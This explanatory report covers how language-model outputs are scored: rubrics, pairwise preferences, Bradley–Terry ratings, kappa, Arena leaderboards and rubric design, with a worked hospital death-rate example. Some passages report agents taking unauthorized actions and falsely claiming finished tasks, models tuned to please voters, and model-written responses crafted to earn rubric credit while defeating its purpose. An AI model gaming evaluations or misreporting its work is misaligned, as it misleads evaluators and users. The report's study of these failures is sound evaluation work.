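# Scoring language-model answers and explanations: rubrics, single measures and overall preferences

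## What is scored, and three ways of scoring it

Evaluating a large language model (LLM) means measuring how good its outputs are. Companies use the results to choose between models and to train new ones, and researchers use them to support claims about what models can do. The output is usually a text that contains an answer and often an explanation, meaning the reasons the model gives for the answer. An evaluator can score one quality of that text, most often whether the final answer is correct. The evaluator can also compare two outputs and pick the better one, or use a rubric, which is a written set of criteria with a description of what earns each score.

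Suppose a hospital has a higher death rate than a small clinic, and someone asks two models whether it follows that the hospital gives worse care. Both correctly answer no. Model A explains that hospitals admit sicker patients, so their death rate would be higher even if the care were equally good. Model B explains that the hospital treats far more patients, so more of them will die. B's reason is mistaken because a death rate is deaths divided by patients, which already adjusts for the hospital's size.

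| What the evaluator records | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | correct | correct |
| Overall preference | preferred | not preferred |
| Rubric: answer (0–1) | 1 | 1 |
| Rubric: explanation (0–2) | 2 | 0 |
| Rubric: same answer in five rewordings | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rubric: argument (0–2) | 1 | 0 |

The two models tie on the final answer. The preference separates them, but it records only a single win for A, and would look the same if A had won on politeness. The rubric shows that B's fault is in its explanation. Its argument line gives one point for a reason that supports the conclusion and one for answering an objection (here, that the hospital's care might be worse as well), and A earns only the first. B is also more consistent in this invented case, because a wrong rule of thumb can produce the same answer every time. The rubric has drawbacks too, since B loses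 points under two headings for one mistake, and someone still has to decide how much A's one slip in five should count against its better explanation.

Scoring the stability line requires more than one response. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a scoring tool, RQEval, that requires at least two answers to the same question to score consistency and replies to reworded versions of the question to score robustness. No line in the table measures faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. Model A could have reached "no" for some other reason and then written its good explanation.

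Cases like B's are common, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, all now old, and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. The rate also depends on the threshold for "flawed", which the paper sets at a score below 0.8 on its own scale.

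*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gives several scores for the same 11,353 responses to problems from a graduate economics exam. The final answer was correct in 62.2% of them, the reasoning was correct in 57.9%, and the explanation was coherent in 85.9%. Stability over five rounds of asking averaged 0.878 on a scale where 1 means that the answer never changed. Coherence and stability scored much higher than correctness, so neither can be used as a substitute for measuring it. The smaller gap between correct answers and correct reasoning could be due entirely to the roughly 7% of responses that contained no explanation and scored zero for reasoning.

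### Two distinctions

Papers use the names of these methods differently, so this report defines them as follows. Single-aspect scoring measures only one quality. Holistic scoring gives one overall score to a single output, with or without a list of things to consider. Analytic scoring gives a separate score to each criterion, such as "names the correct drug", or to each dimension. A dimension is a broader quality, such as correctness or clarity, that one or more criteria measure. A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two outputs is better overall. Education researchers call this method comparative judgement.

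In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for LLMs, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) add an even finer type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. They treat holistic rubrics as a forerunner of true rubrics, because a single verdict does not break quality into parts. They also separate rubrics for the final response from rubrics for the intermediate steps of reasoning, which are needed because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as model B did.

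These names reflect two separate choices, which discussions often confuse. The first is whether the judge assesses one output alone (an absolute judgement) or compares two (a relative one). The second is whether the judge gives one overall verdict or several separate ones.

| | One overall verdict | Several separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | a holistic score, such as 7 out of 10 | an analytic rubric |
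| Relative | a pairwise preference | a winner on each criterion |

Researchers have also built LLM judges for the less familiar combinations. In *PublicAgent* (2025), a system for analysing public data, the judge compares two reports on four criteria, records a win, loss or tie on each, and then names an overall winner. *CriterAlign* (2026) compares two pieces of code criterion by criterion before reaching a final verdict, and contrasts this with the usual rubric procedure of scoring each response alone and comparing the totals. *PReMISE* (2026) uses a rubric to guide an ordinary pairwise preference. Its judge reads the whole list of criteria, is told that some may not apply, decides how much weight to give the others and returns one verdict, A or B.

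*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field into pairwise comparison, direct assessment on a numeric scale, and rubrics with a yes-or-no verdict per criterion. This is a fair description of common practice, but an experiment that tests pairwise comparison against rubrics changes two things at once. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys score legal documents against detailed rubrics and also choose between pairs of documents. The attorneys made many absolute judgements in the first task and a single relative judgement in the second. Whichever task gives better results, the design cannot show which of these two differences was responsible.

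### From school essays to LLM judges

Both choices are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. He turned this inconsistency into a measuring instrument. The more often judges prefer one handwriting specimen to another, the further apart the two must stand on a scale of excellence. In the simplest version of the law,

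S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the specimens and x₁₂ is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the share of comparisons the first one wins. A share of 50% puts the specimens level. A share of 76% gives an x₁₂ of about 0.71, and so a distance of one unit. Thurstone's first requirement was a specification of what the judge is to compare, be it weight, greyness or excellence. An evaluator who asks only which of two responses is "better" leaves each judge to fill that in. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a related formula, now the usual one for turning the wins and losses of language models into strength scores.

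The writing scholar Vanguri, in *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) About Style*, traces the rubric as teachers now know it to a list of five qualities from Diederich, French and Carlton's *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). The researchers gave 300 essays by college freshmen to 53 readers, among them English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, with no common standard to follow. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the essays received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and the median correlation between readers was 0.31. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together, and found five "schools of thought". They used the readers' comments to describe what each school cared about most: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics or wording.

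However, people who shared a list could still mean different things by the words on it. Vanguri collected 120 rubrics from writing teachers and found the word "style" in only 23. Across those 23, it had seven different meanings, from eloquence to the formatting of references.

In 2004 the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed reviving Thurstone's method, as comparative judgement, to replace marking. He argued that adding up many small judgements increases reliability but reduces validity. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried the method on 564 geography essays. Twenty-three teachers and examiners read pairs of essays on screen and chose the stronger, while software paired essays of similar standing so that few comparisons were wasted. The rank order had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Researchers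 have since disputed how much the adaptive choice of pairs itself accounts for such high figures. Whitehouse and Pollitt also concede that a holistic choice provides no visible criteria, which matters to students and teachers. Their judges did have official statements of what is important in geography to guide them.

In 2023 researchers began using language models for both kinds of judgement. An LLM judge is a model prompted with the question, one or two responses, sometimes a rubric or a reference answer, and an instruction to score or choose. Chen and colleagues date the two best-known early examples to that year: MT-Bench, which asked for an overall judgement, and G-Eval, which scored separate dimensions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the pairwise version as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the label of the preferred response.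 For analytic scoring, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, send each criterion to the judge in a separate call to limit the halo effect, also seen in human graders, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate criteria.

### Rank correlation and kappa

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people or another judge, mostly using two statistics.

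Rank correlation measures whether two judges put the same items in the same order. The usual form is Spearman's, written ρ. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The value is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If an expert ranks five responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. With few items the statistic is coarse. Yang and colleagues rank three documents per legal task, and with three items a single swap of neighbours takes ρ from 1 down to 0.5, which is why they average over 30 tasks.

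Rank correlation also does not detect leniency, since a judge that adds a point to every score does not change their order. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations in early 2026, its scores ran 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, but their rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81. Such leniency may do no harm when the scores are used to choose the best of several models, but it does when they are used to decide whether a model passes a fixed standard.

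For yes-or-no criteria the obvious measure is the percentage of verdicts on which two raters agree, and it can mislead badly. Take two raters who apply 200 criteria. Each marks 180 of them (90%) as met, and they agree on 170 (85%). But two raters who said "met" 90% of the time at random, without reading anything, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

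Here it is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each rater marked 20 criteria as not met, but only five of those were the same. The raters agree mostly because most criteria are easy to meet. They hardly agree on the failures, which are what an evaluator usually wants to find.

Lower percentage agreement can therefore go with a higher kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Claude Sonnet-4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, again in early 2026, as judges of research reports written by AI systems. The two gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, less than the raters above, but kappa was 0.53, which implies chance agreement of only about 54%. When nearly every output meets a criterion, a few disagreements can make kappa low even for careful raters, so a report of kappa should also give the share of "met" verdicts. For graded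 scales, weighted kappa treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

### Construct validity

A score has construct validity if it measures the quality people say it measures. Two judges can agree perfectly on scores that lack it. If both reward length, for example, their kappa will be high even though their scores don't measure quality. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and "reasoning" in a language model can't be observed directly either.

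*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to LLM benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Either the task or the metric can fail to represent the phenomenon. For example, a model that remembers a problem from its training data will match the answer without reasoning, and will get the same score as a model that worked it out.

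Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching was by far the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks and alone by 40.7%. LLM judges appeared in 17.1%, but the sample ends in 2024, so this figure is weak evidence of practice in 2026. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The reviewers' coding was also difficult. On 46 papers that two of them coded independently, the average kappa was 0.52, in a variant that treats every option as equally likely by chance.

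The finding most relevant to rubrics is that in 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon a benchmark set out to measure was a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues advise measuring these abilities separately, though they say a combined score can be useful where no single measure is adequate.

Using separate scores requires evidence that they measure different qualities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classic tests. Measures of the same quality should correlate (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should also distinguish different qualities (discriminant validity). For the hospital question, two raters' explanation scores should correlate across many responses, and more strongly with each other than with the correctness of the answer. If a judge gives a high explanation score whenever the answer is right, model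 B gets full marks despite its mistake about death rates, and the four lines of the rubric provide little more information than the first.

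## Aggregate preference scores: how they are computed and what they mix together

In the hospital example, the evaluator's preference for model A was a single vote. Thousands of such votes, collected over many questions, can place every model on a common scale, and a model's position on that scale is its aggregate preference score. The best-known scores of this kind come from Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena.

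### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a question, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the rankings only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists further filters. As of July 2025, one filter removed about 10% of votes because their prompts repeated very common ones, and another removed fewer than 4% because the visitor had tried to make a model reveal its identity.

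The site then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes. This formula gives each language model one number, its strength, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance. If A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, its odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1, and the gap a − b is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.85. With many models, no set of strengths will match every observed win rate exactly, so software finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. The formula doesn't cover ties, which analysts often count as half a win for each side.

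The fitted scores also predict results for pairs that were never compared directly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 1.69, and the formula predicts that A will beat C in 84% of comparisons.

The last step converts strengths to the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of strength is therefore 400/ln 10, or 173.7 points, and a 70% win rate is a lead of about 147 points. Chess federations calculate Elo ratings differently, by moving points from loser to winner after each game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that a score updated this way adapts when conditions change but never settles on a final value. Arena switched to fitting all the votes at once in December 2023, although many people still call the results Elo scores.

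A small gap on this scale means that two models beat each other about equally often. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text rankings with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the standings from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Under the formula, that 7-point lead corresponds to a 51% win rate. Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, should still win 44% of its comparisons with the leader.

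Sampling error also makes the order uncertain. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first at 1507 ± 5, from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 second at 1505 ± 4, from 72,099. To show this uncertainty, Arena publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's rank. The best possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of this model's interval. Claude Fable 5 could therefore have ranked first, or as low as third or lower, because the third-placed model had 1504 points and the bottom of Fable 5's interval was 1502.

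New models are much harder to rank. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and usually collects more. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, 1,000 votes give a margin of error of roughly ±22 points. That interval is about 44 points wide, slightly more than the gap between first and 22nd place in November.

### What one number leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that strength is a single quantity. Suppose instead that three responses have different virtues:

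| | Correctness | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Response Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Response Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose also that every rater prefers whichever response is better on at least two of the three aspects. X then beats Y on correctness and completeness, Y beats Z on correctness and clarity, and Z beats X on clarity and completeness. These preferences form a cycle, which Condorcet described for elections in 1785.

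If raters compare each pair equally often, every response wins half its comparisons, and the fitted model gives all three the same strength. It predicts that each response has a 50% chance of beating either of the others, although the raters were unanimous on every pair. Three identical responses judged by coin toss would get the same ratings. The rubric totals also tie, at 6 points each, but an evaluator who has kept the table can still see that X is the most correct and the least clear.

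The circle causes more trouble when raters compare some pairs more often than others. Suppose they compare X with Y ten times and the other two pairs once each. X then has ten wins and one loss, and the fit places it about 215 Elo points above Z, even though Z won their only comparison. The uneven numbers of comparisons determine which of the three ranks first, whereas if strength were a single quantity, they would make some ratings less certain without systematically favouring any of the three.

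*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) describes a related problem, which researchers there found when they compared several ranking methods. Bradley–Terry rankings could be accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and could otherwise make a newer model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a ranking system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. In July 2025, Arena began to weight each vote in inverse proportion to how often that kind of match-up occurs. In the example above, each vote between X and Y would count for a tenth, and the three responses would be level again. Arena acknowledges that this correction widens the confidence intervals, so more models tie.

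The ratings are relative. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that a score reflects match-ups "against other models in the pool". Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so the zero point is a convention, and adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the documentation of a similar site for synthetic speech, explains that its ratings centre on 1500 so that they read like familiar Elo scores. Ratings would stay the same if every model improved equally, and one model would still win each vote on a medical question that every model in the pool answered wrongly.

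Ranks depend even more on which models are in the pool. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 points in early September and 1503 in mid-November, but it fell from second place to eighth as newer models joined. A hospital cannot determine from either the rating or the rank whether the model is accurate enough to use.

### Which qualities voters reward

A rating combines everything that influenced the voters, and researchers have tried to separate those influences afterwards. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) did this for explanations in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*. They took existing human votes on 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, which GPT-4o had selected, and on 80 questions from MT-Bench. Then they scored the competing explanations on twelve attributes: faithfulness, hallucination, repetition, informativeness, plausibility, self-consistency, consistency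 with the source, grammar, arithmetic accuracy, conciseness, completeness and correctness.

Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model OLMo 32B) produced the scores. The three lead authors also scored a random sample. For each set of scores, the researchers trained a decision-tree model to predict from the twelve attributes which explanations people had preferred, then used a method called SHAP to find which attributes the predictions relied on.

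SHAP divides each prediction among the attributes used to make it. Suppose the average predicted chance of winning is 50%, and the prediction for one explanation is 80%. SHAP adds the attributes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Correctness might account for 15 of the 30 extra percentage points, completeness for 10 and grammar for 5. Averaging the size of these contributions over all the explanations ranks the attributes by influence.

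With two datasets and four sets of scores, there were eight such rankings. The table counts how often an attribute reached the top five.

| Attribute | Times in the top five, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 8 |
| Completeness | 7 |
| Plausibility | 5 |
| Faithfulness | 1 |

Plausibility matters here because the researchers defined it as whether an explanation seems believable "regardless of truth". When GPT-4o did the scoring, plausibility was the strongest predictor on both datasets, ahead of correctness. Model B's explanation in the hospital example could score well on plausibility because more patients do mean more deaths, and a voter who missed the mistake about rates might well prefer B.

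However, the study does not establish that voters reward plausible errors. Correct explanations usually sound plausible as well, and when two inputs are correlated, SHAP cannot show which one the voters responded to. Scoring may have strengthened this correlation, because each judge gave all twelve scores in one reply, the arrangement most open to a halo effect. A direct test would need pairs in which the more plausible explanation is the wrong one. The low count for faithfulness is also weak evidence, because a judge who reads only the text cannot see the computation that produced it.

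Some results are also hard to interpret. Conciseness counted against an explanation in two rankings and in its favour in three others. On MT-Bench, with the authors' own scores, agreement with the problem statement made an explanation *less* likely to win, which may be due to chance, as there were only 80 questions. The authors note that using more annotators and measuring how far they agree would strengthen the findings.

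Li and colleagues then calculated a separate Elo ranking for each attribute, using the higher average score from the three LLM judges instead of the human vote to decide each comparison. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1 took the top three positions on both datasets, much as they did in the overall ranking. But Claude-v1 did badly on repetition, and on MT-Bench GPT-3.5-Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy and self-consistency. These models date from 2023, so the standings are out of date, but the procedure still works with newer models and could let a leaderboard keep several scores for each one.

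### Correcting for length and style

Arena's own approach is to estimate the effect of superficial features and subtract it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the method in 2024. They added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g × z)))

Here z is the difference in length between the two responses divided by their combined length, and g is the effect of length on voters, estimated along with the strengths. Dividing by the combined length makes the same difference in tokens (the word fragments that models process) count for more when the responses are short. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, while responses of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists.

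Suppose A's responses are usually three times as long as B's, so that z is 0.5, and A wins 60% of the votes. Without the correction, A leads by 70 Elo points. If g, estimated from votes across the whole site, is 0.81, length accounts for the entire lead, and the corrected ratings are equal. The calculation can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the same model writes long responses to some questions and short ones to others.

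Length had the largest effect of the style factors. After the style correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

The paper also describes the method's main weakness, which is that a longer response may be better *because* it is longer, for instance when it sets out the reasoning step by step. The correction then counts part of a good explanation's value as style. Ordinary votes cannot separate the effects of style and quality, so the paper proposes randomized trials.

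Arena has since extended the approach in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), which also controls for the number of emojis in a response and its emotional tone, graded in five steps from very negative to very positive. The text, vision, search and document rankings are now available with and without style control, according to the notes to Arena's public dataset. Arena made the uncorrected version the default for search rankings in August 2025, after noticing that style affects votes on search results differently.

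In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two more biases. It had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's competing site corrects for loading time in addition to length and formatting, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

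Every correction of this kind requires deciding what should not count as quality. A voter may reasonably prefer headers because they make a long answer easier to use, but the correction removes that preference from the score. Arena asks voters for an overall judgement without fixed criteria, but applies a short list of criteria after the vote.

### Critics of the arenas

Much of the criticism concerns how companies use the rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies tested models privately on Chatbot Arena and published only selected scores, that developers of proprietary models had more access to the site's data than open-source developers, and that the site had dropped many models without telling the companies behind them. According to the researchers' account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the work began after they submitted an open model,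 Aya Expanse, and noticed that it appeared in fewer comparisons than proprietary models did. They asked the organizers in November 2024 and learned that a few companies were privately testing several variants.

Private testing can raise a score without improving anything. If ten equally good variants each have a rating that is accurate to within ±20 points, the highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 15 points too high by luck. That error is similar to the 14-point gap between first and third place in November 2026.

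When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of its Maverick model on the Arena leaderboard differed from the publicly downloadable one. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

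The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 2026, address some of the objections. All companies may test several variants, within the limits of the system. If a company later releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and these votes are unaffected by luck in the private test. Retired models appear on a public list. Outsiders can check the calculation because LMArena released its ranking code as open source, though only part of the voting data is public.

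The objection about data still applies, because Arena shares conversations from private tests with the companies involved to help them improve their models. A company that can afford to test more variants therefore learns more about what voters like. The rules also don't solve the more basic problem that a model made to please voters can earn the same rating as one that gives better answers.

Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using signals such as whether users download the agent's files, express disapproval or have to ask again. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. Separate measures need careful definition too. One signal originally scored how quickly an agent recovered from failed commands, so an agent that never made a mistake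 got no credit. Arena replaced it in October with a measure of failures per command.

### The case for preferences

Supporters of overall preferences see the lack of fixed criteria as an advantage. Yang and colleagues, who collected the attorneys' judgements of legal documents, argue that a rubric requires experts to specify in advance everything that matters, so it misses whatever they did not foresee. In their view, experienced lawyers can recognise nuance, creativity, strategic judgement and persuasive force in a brief but find it hard to say what these qualities consist of. Comparing briefs lets lawyers use that knowledge without putting it into words.

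Legal briefs have no answer key, and the outcome of the case is a poor substitute because it also depends on the facts and on how clear the law is. A client with a strong brief may still lose, or may win with a weak one.

The second argument is that comparing is easier than scoring. Yang and colleagues trace this to Thurstone's observation that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. Comparing is also faster. Their attorneys spent less than half as much time on the comparisons as on the rubrics. Experiments have produced mixed results on which method is more accurate.

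A third argument for public leaderboards concerns whose judgement counts. LMArena calls human preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex" and says that everyone should be able to contribute to progress in AI. Its visitors ask their own questions, which cover a much wider range than a committee's test set. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025) say in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* that Elo remains the gold standard because it captures both stylistic preferences and abilities that are hard to quantify.

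This third argument is in tension with the first. Tacit expertise can justify a lawyer's preference between two briefs, but not that of a visitor who cannot tell whether either brief is sound. In November 2025 Arena introduced an "expert" ranking based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. People who ask difficult questions may often know the subject, but the ranking does not test whether the voters are experts.

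Each vote is quick, but a leaderboard needs a great many. To find an easier substitute, Ramaswamy and colleagues had 24 models act as judges and measured how consistently each one picked the same winner when comparing the same two models repeatedly. This consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Arena ratings, but only 0.12 within the strongest group. Ratings estimated this way were off by an average of 35 points, almost as much as the gap between first and 22nd place in November 2026, so the method can distinguish strong models from weak ones but cannot rank the leaders.

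Yang and colleagues also concede that preferences are harder to break down or audit once they are combined into a ranking. A law firm might learn that senior lawyers preferred one associate's brief to another's in seven of ten comparisons, but the associate who lost would still not know whether to improve the research, the argument or the prose.

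## How a rubric is written

The associate could use a rubric to see which part of the brief to improve, but only if the rubric's writer has already decided which parts to score and what earns a point. Rubric writers usually make these decisions in the same order, then review them after trying the rubric on real outputs.

### From dimensions to points

The writer first chooses the dimensions that matter for the task. The survey by Chen and colleagues sorts criteria by source. Some come from the task itself, such as a word limit the user set. Others come from existing outputs, which show the mistakes models tend to make, or from outside standards such as statutes or financial guidelines.

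A dimension such as "accuracy" is too broad to mark consistently, so the writer splits it into criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions for a language model to do this, and most of them would suit a human writer too. Each criterion should cover one thing. If a criterion requires a response to name George Washington as the first US president and also to mention his two terms, neither a pass nor a fail is correct for a response that does only one. A criterion should also contain the facts needed to apply it. "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "Mentions the capital of Canada", because with the second version a judge who thinks the capital is Toronto will pass a response that says Toronto. No two criteria should penalise the same error.

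*PReMISE* uses a panel of three LLM judges to check whether each criterion is well formed. A well-formed criterion measures a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies. A judge must also be able to apply it using only the prompt, the response and any material supplied with them. The criterion "Is based on careful research" fails this last requirement because a judge can't tell from the response how much research went into it.

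Next comes the form of the verdict. Yes-or-no criteria are easier to apply and to check, but they give no credit for an explanation that is partly right. A graded scale does, as long as the writer describes every level. For the explanation in the hospital question, the levels might be:

- 0: gives no reason, or a mistaken one
- 1: says that the two groups of patients differ, but not why this affects the death rate
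- 2: explains that sicker patients would die more often even if the care were equally good

If a rubric doesn't describe what each score on a scale means, one judge could give a 1 where another gives a 2. The writer could also replace a three-point scale with two yes-or-no criteria, one for each step up.

The rubric's writer then gives each criterion points according to how much it matters, and sets penalties for harmful content. The choice of points can change which model scores highest. Penalties work best when they describe something a response does, rather than something it leaves out. If a rubric gives points for recommending a doctor and also deducts points for failing to recommend one, it counts the same omission twice.

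Examples help judges with borderline cases, and the most useful ones are responses that seem to deserve credit but don't. *PReMISE* can add such an example to a weak criterion. It can also limit when the criterion applies, state what should not earn credit, or cap the score. To test these edits, the researchers had a model write responses designed to score highly while violating the purpose of a criterion. These attempts succeeded 46.4% of the time before the edits and 36.0% afterwards.

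### Repairing a short rubric

Suppose someone drafts this rubric for the hospital question.

| Draft criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| 1. Says that the higher death rate does not prove worse care | 3 |
| 2. Explains that the hospital admits sicker patients | 4 |
| 3. Mentions that the two groups of patients differ in how ill they are | 2 |
| 4. Reasons well | 3 |
| 5. Discusses the hospital and the clinic | 1 |

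Any response that meets criterion 2 also meets criterion 3, so it gets six points for one idea. The writer should therefore delete criterion 3.

Criterion 4 is vague. A judge might well pass Model B's explanation, that more patients mean more deaths, because it sounds logical. Naming the mistake in the criterion and attaching a penalty to it would fix this.

Criterion 5 can also be removed. Every response that addresses the question will pass it, so it adds a point to every score and doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones.

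Under the draft, a response could also earn full marks while saying that the hospital's care is just as good as the clinic's, which the figures don't establish either. The new rubric needs a criterion for recognising that the hospital's care might be worse after all.

| Repaired criterion | Points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the higher death rate does not prove worse care | 3 | 3 | 3 |
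| Explains that the hospital admits sicker patients, who would die more often even with equally good care | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Says that the hospital's care might still be worse | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attributes the higher rate to the hospital's larger number of patients | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total, out of 10 | | 7 | −1 |

Model B's response now scores lower than a bare "no", which would get 3. That order is right if a false explanation does more harm than no explanation. An evaluator who disagrees can reduce the penalty.

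Some of these faults are hard to see until the rubric is applied to real outputs. For *Prosa*, a benchmark of 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 12,920 yes-or-no criteria. Three LLM judges applied these to the responses of 16 models. The researchers then removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed, criteria that the two best models failed while the worst one passed, and criteria whose verdict changed when the same judge marked the same model three times. After this removed 34.9% of the criteria, the average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking grew from 2.22 to 3.26 points.

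Most of that growth could come from dividing by fewer criteria. If all 16 models had scored the same on every deleted criterion, this alone would have widened the gaps by 54%. The wider gaps are easier to read, but they are weak evidence that the remaining criteria measure quality better. Deleting criteria that every model passes makes sense only for ranking models. A hospital that wants to know whether a model meets a fixed standard should keep the criterion "does not invent a dose", even if no model has failed it so far.

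### General rubrics, specific rubrics and HealthBench

The hospital rubric works for only one question, whereas a general rubric, with criteria such as accuracy and clarity, works for thousands. A general rubric takes little work to write and puts every response on the same scale, but it leaves the judge to work out what accuracy requires in each case. *PReMISE* gives the example of a shop whose policy allows 30 days to return electronics. A judge told to look for a helpful, factual and clear answer may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days. A flaw in a general rubric also affects the scores for every question it is applied to.

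HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the best-known benchmark with a rubric for each question. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health. The model under test writes the next reply, and a judge model marks it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public reimplementation, counts 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper on treatment planning that uses the benchmark, HealthBench took a year to compile and the physicians had 26 types of medical training between them. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, just under ten per conversation.

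The judge gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the score for the conversation is

score = (points of all criteria met, including penalties) / (sum of all positive points)

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) prints the physicians' rubric for one health question. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Nine criteria are worth 7 to 10 points each, for a total of 75, and five more carry penalties of 10 points each. Suppose a response urges immediate transfer to a hospital, which meets four criteria worth 37 points in total, and lists the serious warning signs, which earns another 9. It also recommends the McRoberts manoeuvre, which a woman in labour cannot perform on herself, and so loses 10. Its score is (37 + 9 − 10) / 75, or 0.48.

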